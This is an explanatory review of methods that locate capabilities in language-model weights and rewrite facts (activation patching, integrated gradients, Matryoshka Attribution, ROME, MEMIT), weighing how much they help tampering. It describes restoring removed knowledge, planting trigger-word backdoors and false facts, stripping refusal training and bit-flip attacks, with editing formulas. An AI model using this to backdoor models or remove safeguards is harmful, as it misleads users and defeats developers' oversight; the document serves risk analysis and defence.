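# Dual-Use Risk of Tools That Locate Capabilities in Model Weights

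## Why finding a capability in the weights can serve both removal and tampering

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that it learns in training. Researchers have developed localization methods, which estimate which weights a particular piece of knowledge, skill or safety behaviour depends on. A developer who has this information can try to correct or remove the behaviour. Someone else can use the same information to restore it or to add a different one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, calls such techniques "inherently dual-use". Its examples include ROME and MEMIT, two methods for rewriting individual facts in a model, which work equally well for true and false facts.

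There is little dispute that tools for locating capabilities can serve both removal and tampering. It is much less clear how much this matters, because people who want to tamper with a model already have other ways to do it.

### Weights, checkpoints and open release

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes a number on. The numbers that flow between neurons while the model runs are called activations. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image model, where early layers might detect edges while deeper ones pick out faces. Programmers don't assign these roles, which emerge from a very large number of small adjustments that a training algorithm makes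 to the weights when the output is wrong. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one stage of training. In practice it is a set of large files, and anyone who has the files can copy or change them.

Nobody assigned jobs to the parts of the network, so there is no index of which part does what, and the visible parts are a poor substitute for one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews the evidence that a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things, and that attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, do the same. Finding a capability therefore takes a method. The main kind is attribution algorithms, which score each component by its contribution to a behaviour.

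Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which contains a great deal of information but mostly just continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, they refine the base model with example answers, rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. This produces an instruct model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

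*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights, which gives a sense of what the second stage changes. The comparison used a special prompt to get the base version to answer like an assistant. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the base model scored 67.6% and the instruct model 69.1%. On IFEval, which measures whether a model follows explicit instructions, the scores were 27.5% and 74.7%. Post-training therefore added little knowledge but changed the model's behavior a lot. Refusal is part of that behavior, so a model that declines to answer a dangerous question may well contain the answer.

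Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Developers of closed models keep the weights and let users send requests through a website or API, so they can filter inputs and outputs and cut off users who abuse the service. Those controls disappear once the weights are public. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists what distinguishes open release: more people get access, they can customize the model far more, they can run it on their own machines, the developer cannot take it back, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. Much of the benefit comes from these same properties. A hospital can run such a model without sending patient data elsewhere, and nearly all outside research on model internals needs the weights.

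Tampering depends on the ability to change the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) treats modification of weights and internal states as a threat only to open-weight models, because users of closed models cannot access either. This is nearly right, but some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, that is, train it further on their own data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that this service can override safety training too. Open-weight models are also too capable to ignore, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them only several months behind the best closed models.

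### What developers want from localization

The most obvious use is correcting facts that have gone out of date. Retraining a large model to change one fact is very expensive. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how this led to model editing, which aims to change a chosen fact and leave the rest alone. One family of editing methods first locates the weights associated with the fact and then changes them directly.

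Removal is more ambitious. A developer may want a model that is good at biology but cannot help anyone make a pathogen more dangerous. Unlearning methods try to achieve this after training, but they can suppress knowledge without deleting it, so that it no longer shows in the model's answers but remains in the weights. Tse and colleagues, writing for the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, report that existing unlearning techniques have tended to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Localization could help developers target the removal better and check whether any of the knowledge is left.

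Developers can also use these tools to audit safety training. If refusals depend on a small, separable set of weights, the safeguard will probably be easy to strip out, and a developer would want to know that before release. Arora and colleagues present their work partly as this kind of audit. Their method compares a base and an instruct checkpoint to find which differences produce refusal, and they argue that the result reveals a risk in publishing both checkpoints together.

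So far these are mostly hopes. Bengio and colleagues note that interpretability, the study of how models work inside, has seen little use in production systems. But the argument for dual use holds even if the methods are immature. Localization ranks a model's components by how much a behaviour depends on them, and that ranking is equally informative to someone who wants to remove the behaviour and someone who wants to restore it.

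### Three kinds of tampering

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as modification of a model's weights or internal representations. It separates malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its safeguards. Accidental tampering is common, but knowing where a capability is located makes no difference to it, because the developer isn't trying to target anything in the weights. The concern here is deliberate changes that go against the developer's intent.

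The developer of a homework helper for schools might have removed the model's knowledge of the plot of a novel that appears in next month's exam, and trained the model to give hints but never full solutions.

- **Restoring a removed capability.** A pupil's older brother changes the weights so that the model can recount the novel again. Whether he can do this cheaply depends on how the developer removed the plot. If the knowledge is still there under the surface, he has only to uncover it. If it is gone, he has to teach it afresh, and for that he needs a copy of the book.
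- **Planting a backdoor or a false fact.** Someone edits the model so that it gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. That is a false fact, and every pupil who asks will get it. A backdoor stays hidden until a trigger appears: the model behaves normally unless the question contains the word "marmalade", and then it recommends a particular brand of pencil. Youssef and colleagues give a version with more at stake, in which a bank uses a model to judge loan applications and the model approves any that contains the attacker's chosen words.
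- **Disabling a safety behaviour.** Someone changes the weights so that the model hands over full solutions. It could always work them out. Only the habit of withholding them has gone.

The three kinds of tampering make different demands on the attacker. Disabling a behaviour leaves the underlying capability intact. Restoring a removed capability works only to the extent that the removal was incomplete or the attacker can supply what is missing. A planted behaviour usually has to go unnoticed. Concealment is the main concern for someone planting a backdoor, but it doesn't matter to someone who strips the refusals from a model for private use.

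### Who might tamper

Tse and colleagues sort possible actors by skill and resources, from ordinary users to groups that could rival a developer. For localization, sorting them by what they can access is more useful.

One kind of user downloads a model and alters it for personal use. This user has all the weights, plenty of time and no need for secrecy, and is limited mainly by money and expertise.

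Some people alter a model and pass it on. They matter more than their numbers suggest, because ordinary users can download the result. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, whose safety training somebody had deliberately removed. Other users had repackaged each of them 2.4 times on average. The same survey found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use such models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Redistributors can also hide what they changed. Youssef and colleagues observe that sharing platforms do not verify how an uploaded model differs from the model it was based on, so a person can present a doctored copy as an improved one, under a name very like the real one.

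An insider with write access, at the developer or at a company that hosts the model, can change the files that serve its users. Bengio and colleagues discuss insiders who might steal closed weights. Tampering is a different problem, and worse in one respect, because the insider doesn't have to move any files outside the company. But the insider has to avoid detection by colleagues, who test the model and compare its files with earlier copies.

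The last actor can deliberately corrupt a few stored bits but cannot retrain the model. Computers store each weight as a short string of bits, often sixteen, and a memory fault can flip one from zero to one or back. Flipping certain bits can turn a small number into an enormous one. At sixteen bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights occupies 128 billion bits, so a few random flips would almost never produce the effect the attacker wants.

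### The question of marginal uplift

Marginal uplift is how much a tool increases an attacker's success, or lowers their costs, compared with the methods already available. The idea comes from the debate over open release. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that anyone who claims an open model is dangerous should identify the threat and the people behind it, describe the risk and the defences that exist without the model, and only then present evidence of added risk. The claimant should also explain how defences might adapt and state the assumptions involved. The group checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this scheme and found six incomplete.

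The scheme needs a different baseline when applied to localization. Kapoor and colleagues compare a world that has the open model with one that has only closed models and older technology such as web search. With a localization tool, the model is already available, as are tampering methods that work without knowing where a capability is located. The relevant comparison is therefore between tampering that uses the capability's location and tampering that does not.

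The risk of localization and the risk of open-weight models are therefore separate questions. An open model might be very dangerous and yet so easy to retrain that a map of its weights adds no further risk. Keeping a model closed avoids the risks of open release, but a map of its weights could still help the insider or the person flipping bits, since neither needs a public download.

Removing the safeguards from a downloaded model already takes little effort. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current fine-tuning methods meant to suppress harmful capabilities. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models and found at least one highly effective form of tampering for each. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026),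 which presents a method for tracing how a model arrives at its answer to a single prompt, acknowledges that someone might use such findings to modify the parts of a model that matter for safety. But it argues that simpler weight edits and fine-tuning already dominate the threat, and that the method does not materially add to it. Researchers have an interest in reaching this conclusion about their own tool, but it is hard to dispute in the case of someone who wants to strip refusals from a downloaded model.

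This argument is less convincing for the other cases. Locating a target matters if it makes tampering easier, more precise, harder to notice, or possible where it was not, and not everyone benefits equally. Where fine-tuning already takes minutes, locating the target saves little time. Precision matters more, since crude tampering can damage a model's general abilities, and a redistributor wants a model that people will use. How hard tampering is to notice depends partly on how many weights it changes and by how much. Youssef and colleagues argue that editing has an advantage here because full fine-tuning can change every weight and typically needs a thousand examples or more, whereas ROME needs one example per fact and changes at most 1% of the weights. They compare the typical requirements of each method rather than two attackers with the same goal, so their comparison gives a reason to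 expect uplift but doesn't measure it. Locating a target most clearly seems to make tampering possible for an attacker who can change only a few bits, since most of that attacker's task is knowing which bits to change.

The marginal approach has a weakness. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive model releases can add up to a large one, even if each looked acceptable at the time. The same objection applies to tools, because each published method becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Every paper in a long series could correctly report that it adds almost no risk, even as the series makes tampering much easier.

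## How attribution methods find the weights behind a behaviour

An attribution method can score components as large as a whole layer or as small as one neuron. Most methods start with activations because they are easier to experiment on than weights.

The experiments usually need a pair of inputs. Take the sentence "When Alice and Bob sat down, Bob passed the salt to", which a competent model completes with "Alice". In a second version Alice passes the salt, so the right answer is "Bob". Before a model picks its next word, it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. The logit for "Alice" minus the logit for "Bob" measures how strongly the model favours "Alice" over "Bob". This value should be positive for the first sentence and negative for the second. Researchers use an attribution method to find the components responsible for this change.

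### Swapping one component at a time

The most direct approach, usually called activation patching, is to intervene on the model's activations. Researchers run the model on the second sentence and save the activations. Then they run it on the first sentence, but replace one component's activation with its saved value and let the rest of the model run normally. The component's score is the drop in the preference for Alice. They repeat this for each component separately.

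The great advantage of exact patching is that it measures a component's effect directly instead of estimating it. But it needs a separate run for every component, and a model with eight billion weights has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), a standard test for attribution methods that covers four models. They could patch individual connections exactly only in the two smallest, neither of which has much more than half a billion weights.

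Activation patching also has a blind spot, which a toy example makes clear. Suppose that two components both detect that Alice is the right answer, and the rest of the model uses whichever signal is larger:

output = max(a, b), with a = b = 1

In the second sentence both signals are 0. Swapping only a leaves the output at max(0, 1) = 1, and swapping only b also leaves it at 1, so both components score zero, the same as components that do nothing. Swapping both together lowers the output to 0. The two components together produce the whole behaviour, but a method that tests one component at a time misses both.

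Testing every pair of components would catch this case, but a third backup would require testing every triple. Testing every combination of n components takes 2ⁿ runs, which is more than a billion for thirty components. Redundancy also makes the behaviour harder to remove than to restore, because removing it requires finding both a and b, while restoring it requires only one of them to work again.

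Real models seem to have this problem to some degree. Mueller and colleagues measured how far a model's behaviour drifts when it keeps only the connections that a method ranks highest, with 0 as a perfect score. On a name-completion task like the one above, exact patching scored best for GPT-2 Small, at 0.02. For Qwen-2.5 0.5B it scored 0.49, compared with 0.72 for a random ranking and 0.01 for a fast approximation. Exact patching may have done worse there because it tests each connection separately, or because the team ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow. A method that considers many connections at once didn't score best either, so backups are probably not the only cause.

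Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, scored sets of attention heads together. Their prompts contained different numbers of two symbols, and they looked for the heads through which those counts affected the answer of Pythia-410M, a small research model. In one test, they silenced the heads and measured how much of the effect disappeared. In the other, they gave the heads their average output from the opposite condition and measured how closely the effect reappeared. The two tests can disagree, because silencing a head might simply break something in the model. Choosing heads as a set scored higher than ranking the same number of heads by their individual effects. The gap was negligible where one head was enough and largest, at 1.69 against 1.52 out of a possible 2, where the search chose about seven.

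### Estimating the effect from gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when some internal value changes slightly. Training a network requires gradients, and the standard algorithm computes them for every component in a single backward pass. Gradient methods use these gradients to estimate the effects of all the swaps at once.

The simplest is input-times-gradient. Write b for the original input and s for the second one, h(b) and h(s) for the component's activation on each, and ℓ for the logit difference. The score of component H is then

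score(H) = (h(b) − h(s)) × ∂ℓ/∂H, with the gradient at b

A gradient-based score estimates the effect of replacing a component's value on one input with its value on another. It multiplies the change in value by the output's sensitivity to the component. The estimate is exact only if that sensitivity stays constant over the whole change, and often it doesn't. Suppose the output is min(x, 1), where the component's value x is 2 on the first input and 0 on the second. At x = 2 a small change has no effect on the output, so the gradient and the score are both 0, but replacing 2 with 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

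Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient at m points along a straight line between the two inputs:

score(H) = (h(b) − h(s)) × (1/m) × Σ ∂ℓ/∂H at x(i), for i = 1 to m, where x(i) = (i/m) b + (1 − i/m) s

In the example, the gradient is 1 along half of the line and 0 along the other half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the right answer, 1.

This takes m backward passes instead of one, which is still very little computation. Mueller and colleagues used five steps, and a version of integrated gradients performed best on average among the methods they compared. On the name task with Qwen-2.5, it cut the error from 0.15 to 0.02. More steps don't always help. On a set of hard school science questions, the single-step estimate for Llama 3.1 8B had a slightly lower error, at 0.18 against 0.22.

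Both methods are still approximations, and swapping a component with a high score may have little effect. They don't solve the problem of backups either. If a is 1 and b is 0.9 in the max example, a is the larger signal at every point along the line, so it gets all the credit and b gets none. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods gave different results from the better ones mainly for MLP blocks, the layers of neurons that process each word's representation separately. The results for attention heads were much closer. This makes it harder to locate knowledge, because researchers think MLP blocks hold much of a model's factual information.

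### Learning which components to keep

Mask methods treat attribution as a training problem. Each component gets a number α between 0 and 1, and its activation becomes a blend:

α × (its normal value) + (1 − α) × (its value on the second input)

At α = 1 the component works normally, and at α = 0 it gives the output it would have given for the other sentence. Gradient descent adjusts the α values to preserve the original answer, with a penalty for keeping too many components, while the model's weights stay fixed. Because many components change at once, the method can find combinations that swapping one component at a time would miss.

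The penalty is hard to set and training can be unstable. Each run also gives a mask of roughly one size, so finding the best 1%, 5% and 20% of components requires a separate run for each. Arora and colleagues tried this with two earlier mask methods, and the full set of runs took about fifty times as much compute as their own method.

That method is Matryoshka Attribution, which they published in September 2026. It drops the penalty and learns a single ranking for every size. All scores start at zero, and each training step goes as follows:

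1. Pick a budget k at random, anywhere from one component to all but one.
2. Turn the scores into α values that add up to exactly k. The method does this by adding the same constant to every score and passing the results through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output is always between 0 and 1. A quick numerical search finds the right constant.
3. Run the model with those blends and measure how well it still gives the original answer.
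4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that it would do better.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, their α values are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and with a budget of 2 they are about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. This is a soft version of choosing the top k. The highest scores get most of the budget, but every component keeps a share, so gradient descent can still correct a bad ranking. A larger budget raises every α without changing the order, so the best 1% of components are always among the best 5%. This nesting is why the method is named after Russian dolls. Because k is random, the scores can't be fitted to just one budget.

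Arora and colleagues also prove that the expected scores after a single step of plain gradient descent are a version of integrated gradients. Further training can correct these scores because it measures the effect of actual blends.

In the max example, the method learns to rank one component first and the other last. This ranking is correct if the goal is to preserve the behaviour with as few components as possible, since either one is enough. It would mislead somebody who wanted to remove the behaviour and deleted only the top-ranked component. A researcher can choose a loss function that trains for removal instead, but a ranking made for one purpose won't necessarily suit the other.

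### What the benchmark result means

The relevant part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests whether a method can find a small set of components that is enough for a task. The tasks are completing names, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. For each one, the benchmark keeps the components that the method ranks highest, swaps all the others to their values on the second input, and computes

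faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C is the model with only the chosen components intact, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component swapped. If the full model scores 3, the fully swapped model −3 and the chosen set 1.5, faithfulness is 4.5/6, or 0.75. The benchmark repeats this calculation for chosen sets of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and scores the method by the area under the resulting curve.

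Progress on this measure has been quick. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition using the benchmark did well by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Matryoshka Attribution then took first place on the public leaderboard, averaging 5.6 on a secret test set against 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%.

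A set of components that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. Scores can go far above 1 because some components push against the right answer, and leaving them out makes the preference for that answer stronger than in the original model. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the method is very good at finding the components that favour an answer, not that it reproduces the model's behaviour five times as well.

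The measure also depends mostly on large sets. Half of the area comes from sets that contain between 50% and 100% of the model, and Arora and colleagues calculate that a random ranking gets about 0.25 from that range alone. Small sets matter more for editing or tampering, so the team introduced a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the model still prefers the right answer and gives small sets more weight. Matryoshka Attribution scored higher than integrated gradients on compactness for some types of component and slightly lower for others. Drawing small budgets more often during training put it ahead, but somewhat lowered its main score. Matryoshka Attribution does improve on older methods, but for small targets the improvement is much smaller than the difference between 5.6 and 1.95.

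### From activations to weights

Everything so far concerns activations, which change with each input. Weights stay the same whatever the input, so there is no second value to swap in. Arora and colleagues get one from another checkpoint of the same model. If θ_b and θ_s are the weights of the two checkpoints, the blended model has weights

θ* = θ_b + α (θ_s − θ_b)

with a separate α for each group of weights. A group might be all the weights that feed into one neuron. At α = 0 the group has its values from the first checkpoint and at α = 1 from the second. If a weight is 0.30 in one and 0.50 in the other, an α of 0.25 gives 0.35. The training procedure is otherwise much the same, with a random budget, a soft top-k mask and a ranking at the end. It can also work from a score for the model's whole response instead of a preference between two words, which makes it suitable for behaviours such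 as refusal.

The formula divides up a difference between two checkpoints, so the method can't work without θ_s. A weight that is identical in both checkpoints can't receive any credit, which limits what the method can find. A base model and its instruct version have very similar knowledge, so comparing them is a good way to look for refusal but a poor way to look for knowledge of a subject such as virology. Finding that knowledge would require checkpoints from before and after the model learned it, or from before and after the developer tried to remove it.

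Other methods need only one checkpoint. WAGLE, for example, scores individual weights for unlearning by their relevance to the data the model should forget. Someone with a single downloaded model can use such a method, but it does not directly compare the model with a version that lacks the behaviour.

### Does knowing the location help with editing?

ROME, one of the fact-editing methods from the previous section, rests partly on the intuitive idea that the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. The layer to edit was chosen by causal tracing. This technique adds random noise to the subject of a sentence until the model loses the answer, then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how far the answer's probability recovers. With "Space Needle" as the subject, for instance, noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%, and the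 layers whose restoration raises it again presumably carry the information.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing a fact to particular layers shows where to edit it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, already reproduced correctly, then used ROME to overwrite each one at various layers. Edits generally did not work better at the layers where tracing had found the fact. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

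One reason for caution is that ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer the team tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. But the team got similar results with other editing methods, where success varied more, and with other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than about 3% of additional variation. They suggested an explanation similar to the max example: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They still thought interpretability would probably improve editing eventually.

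Later work has extended the negative result beyond causal tracing. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, looked at truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had picked out the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. Applying that method's own simple edit to those heads worked far better than applying it to random ones. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit at each location, 16 random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training without any restriction to particular heads. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and five were enough on their own. This suggests that location matters much less to someone who can optimise the edit than to someone with a crude editing method.

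The same thing seems to happen with unlearning. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, compared three localization methods with a random choice of the same size, and the random choice scored better on their main measure in both models. The methods may have picked the wrong weights, so the team set up a case where they knew the right ones. They taught each model invented facts while letting only a random tenth of its value vectors change. These are rows of weights in the MLP blocks that are thought to hold facts. Then they tried to remove the facts by changing either that tenth or a different one. Across four unlearning methods, changing the correct tenth gave no significant advantage in the trade-off between forgetting the target facts and keeping the rest.

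Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a further reason for such failures in *Navigating by Old Maps*. When they fine-tuned a model, the set of components responsible for a task changed during training, especially among the attention heads. Fine-tuning only 800 located components preserved arithmetic ability better than fine-tuning the whole model, but fine-tuning 800 random components did about as well. Locating the components in the model as it was after an ordinary fine-tuning run worked considerably better.

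Knowledge in the MLP blocks moved less, and the located components had a small advantage there. The team tried to remove the knowledge behind the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Accuracy fell to 26.4% with located components, 28.4% with random ones and 31.5% with no restriction. General question answering was about the same in all three cases. For induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, the located and random components performed almost equally.

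Some studies do find a clear benefit from localization. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), the benefit depended on what the localization method looked for. Methods that trace effects on the final output, including causal tracing, often did no better than changing the whole model. Edits worked better when the team targeted the layers that first retrieve a fact, before later layers turn it into an answer. To find these layers for facts about athletes' sports, they trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations and looked for the layers where the classifiers could suddenly identify the sport. Edits to these layers held up better when the question changed to multiple choice and when the team retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. Editing the later layers may change the answer but leave the fact available through other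 routes in the model.

*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editing individually chosen neurons gives better results than editing layers chosen by causal tracing, which tended to disturb similar but unrelated facts. Editing by neuron did cause some loss of fluency.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to Lee and colleagues. They too planted knowledge in a known place. They trained models with one and seven billion weights on the personal details of invented people, and allowed each group of people to affect only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Then they ran existing unlearning methods and checked which weights changed. Their measure of precision is 1 if a method changes the weights that store the information more than all others, and 0.5 if it is no better than chance at targeting them. For forgetting email addresses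 in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a simple method given the true location scored 0.915.

Judged only by the model's answers, these two methods were nearly equal at forgetting. When the team then fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked for the addresses again, the method with the true location leaked the fewest. For phone numbers and driving licences, though, the imprecise method limited leaks just as well.

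The two planted-knowledge experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues measured what a model outputs immediately after unlearning, and Boglioni and colleagues also found that locating the knowledge precisely hardly matters at that stage. Targeting the true location did better at keeping the knowledge from coming back, though the comparison is imperfect because that method also used a different training objective from its rivals. Both teams decided in advance where the knowledge would go. Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary training may spread a memory across much of the model, in which case there may be no compact target to find.

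## How locate-and-edit methods rewrite facts and can plant hidden behaviour

ROME can rewrite a fact at layers where causal tracing finds little sign of it, so its success must depend on more than finding the right layer. Much of that success comes from how ROME calculates the change. It treats part of the network as a lookup table and replaces one entry while disturbing the others as little as possible.

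### A layer as a store of keys and values

A transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a layer's MLP block, one weight matrix followed by a simple nonlinear function produces the neurons' activations for each token. A second matrix, W, turns these activations into the block's output, which the model adds to the token's representation for later layers to use.

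In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) call the activations a key and the output a value. When the model processes "Space Needle", the key encodes the subject, and W returns a value that carries facts about it, such as its location in Seattle. If the columns of a matrix K hold all the keys W has to handle, and the columns of V hold the matching values, then training should produce a W that makes WK as close to V as possible.

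W is linear, so a key halfway between two others returns a value halfway between theirs. Unlike a real lookup table, it has no separate entries, so changing the value for one key can change the values for other keys that overlap with it.

To decide where to edit, the team ran causal tracing on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. MLP blocks in the middle layers mattered most at the last token of the subject. Restoring their output there raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for attention.

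### Rewriting one fact with ROME

ROME stands for Rank-One Model Editing. An edit has three steps:

1. Find the subject's key, k\*, by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over several short texts.
2. Search for a value, v\*, that makes the model give the new answer when the block outputs it. A penalty discourages values that change the model's basic idea of what the subject is. The weights stay fixed during this search.
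3. Change W so that k\* returns exactly v\*, while the values for all other keys stay as close as possible to what they were.

The last step needs no training, because it has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here W is the original matrix, Ŵ is the edited one, and ᵀ turns columns into rows. C equals KKᵀ and records which neurons tend to be active together, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The editor doesn't have the model's training data, so ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The numerator of Λ is the difference between the output the editor wants and the output W gives now. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the edited matrix turns k\* into exactly v\*. The change is called "rank-one" because it is one column multiplied by one row.

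Suppose a model has learned that a school's chess club meets on Tuesday, but the club has since moved to Thursday. Keys and values have two numbers each, and the chess club's key is (1, 0). An output of (1, 0) means Tuesday, and (0, 1) means Thursday. W and C are both the identity matrix. W returns every key unchanged, so the model currently answers Tuesday.

The editor wants v\* = (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the denominator is 1. Writing matrices row by row, the edit is

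Ŵ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[−1, 0], [1, 0]] = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

The chess club's key now returns (0, 1), so the edit worked. The book club's key, (0, 1), doesn't overlap with the chess club's, so it still returns (0, 1). But the board games club's key, (0.6, 0.8), does overlap. Before the edit it returned (0.6, 0.8), a mixture of both days that leaned towards Thursday. Now it returns (0, 1.4), with no Tuesday signal and a much stronger Thursday signal, although the editor only meant to change the chess club. This side effect equals the overlap between the two keys, 0.6, times the gap.

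C is meant to reduce such damage. Suppose that in ordinary text the two numbers in a key tend to be large together, as they are for the board games club, so that C = [[1, 0.75], [0.75, 1]]. The same formula then gives Ŵ = [[0, 0.75], [1, 0.25]]. The chess club still moves to Thursday, and the board games club keeps its old value of (0.6, 0.8). But the book club now returns (0.75, 0.25), which is mostly Tuesday. ROME has preserved the value for the common kind of key but distorted the value for a rarer one. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which makes collisions much easier to avoid, but the trade-off remains.

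### Rewriting thousands of facts with MEMIT

ROME edits one fact at a time. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, applied it repeatedly to GPT-J, performance was good up to ten edits but had begun to degrade by 32. Their own method, MEMIT, calculates a single change for a whole batch of facts:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the matrix that MEMIT adds to the original weights, W₀. The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the matching columns of M₁ are the values the editor wants. R = M₁ − W₀K₁ contains the gaps between those values and the current ones. C₀ is similar to C in ROME, but includes a multiplier, λ, that sets how much to prioritize existing knowledge.

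According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the two formulas is that ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT computes the best compromise between new and old facts. With C₀ as the identity matrix, MEMIT would change the chess club's output from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), halfway between Tuesday and Thursday. A smaller λ would move the output closer to Thursday, and a larger one would keep it closer to Tuesday.

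MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Layer 3 supplies about a sixth of the required change, and MEMIT then recalculates what is still missing. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of that, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

In one test, MEMIT inserted 10,000 real facts into GPT-J. The edited model correctly answered 96.7% of questions about those facts, and 89.7% when the questions were reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME made the edits one at a time, the model answered only 21.0% of the questions correctly.

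In a harder test, MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts, and the model was then asked about similar subjects whose facts should have stayed the same. It preferred the right answer for 83.5% of them before editing and 73.7% afterwards. The full set of edits took over seven hours, partly because the team's code did not run the searches for values in parallel. Fine-tuning took about half an hour, but it severely damaged the model's ability to write fluent text.

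### The case for treating editing as a serious risk

The ROME and MEMIT papers both warned that people could use their methods to insert false or harmful information. In February 2025, Youssef and colleagues expanded on this warning, arguing that editing appeals to malicious users because it is accessible, affordable, effective and stealthy.

The paper calls these methods accessible because open-source libraries offer working versions of most of them, with example code, so a user needs little technical skill. It reports that MEMIT takes almost 170 seconds to edit ten facts in a model with seven billion weights. MEND, which trains a separate network to predict the right weight changes, takes under seven seconds once that network exists. The paper calls the methods stealthy mainly because an edited model behaves normally on everything except the target.

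They also compare editing with several forms of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones, while BitFit trains only the bias terms, constants the network adds to its sums.

| Method | Examples needed | Original weights changed | New weights added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1,000 or more | 100% | none |
| LoRA | 100 or more | none | about 1% |
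| BitFit | 100 or more | about 0.01% | none |
| MEND | 1 per fact | up to 4% | none |
| MEMIT | 1 per fact | up to 3.4% | none |
| ROME | 1 per fact | up to 1% | none |

This comparison favours editing less than it first appears to. Fine-tuning with BitFit can change fewer weights than ROME does. Fine-tuning typically uses hundreds of examples to teach a model a new task, whereas ROME changes a single fact. In the ROME paper's experiments, one example was also enough to change a single fact by fine-tuning one layer of GPT-2 XL.

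As evidence that editing is effective, Youssef and colleagues cite ROME's scores on GPT-2 XL. After editing, the model gave the new answer to 99.8% of the edited questions (efficacy) and 88.1% of reworded versions (generalization). GPT-2 XL is a small, old model, and simple fine-tuning reached 99.6% efficacy in the same test.

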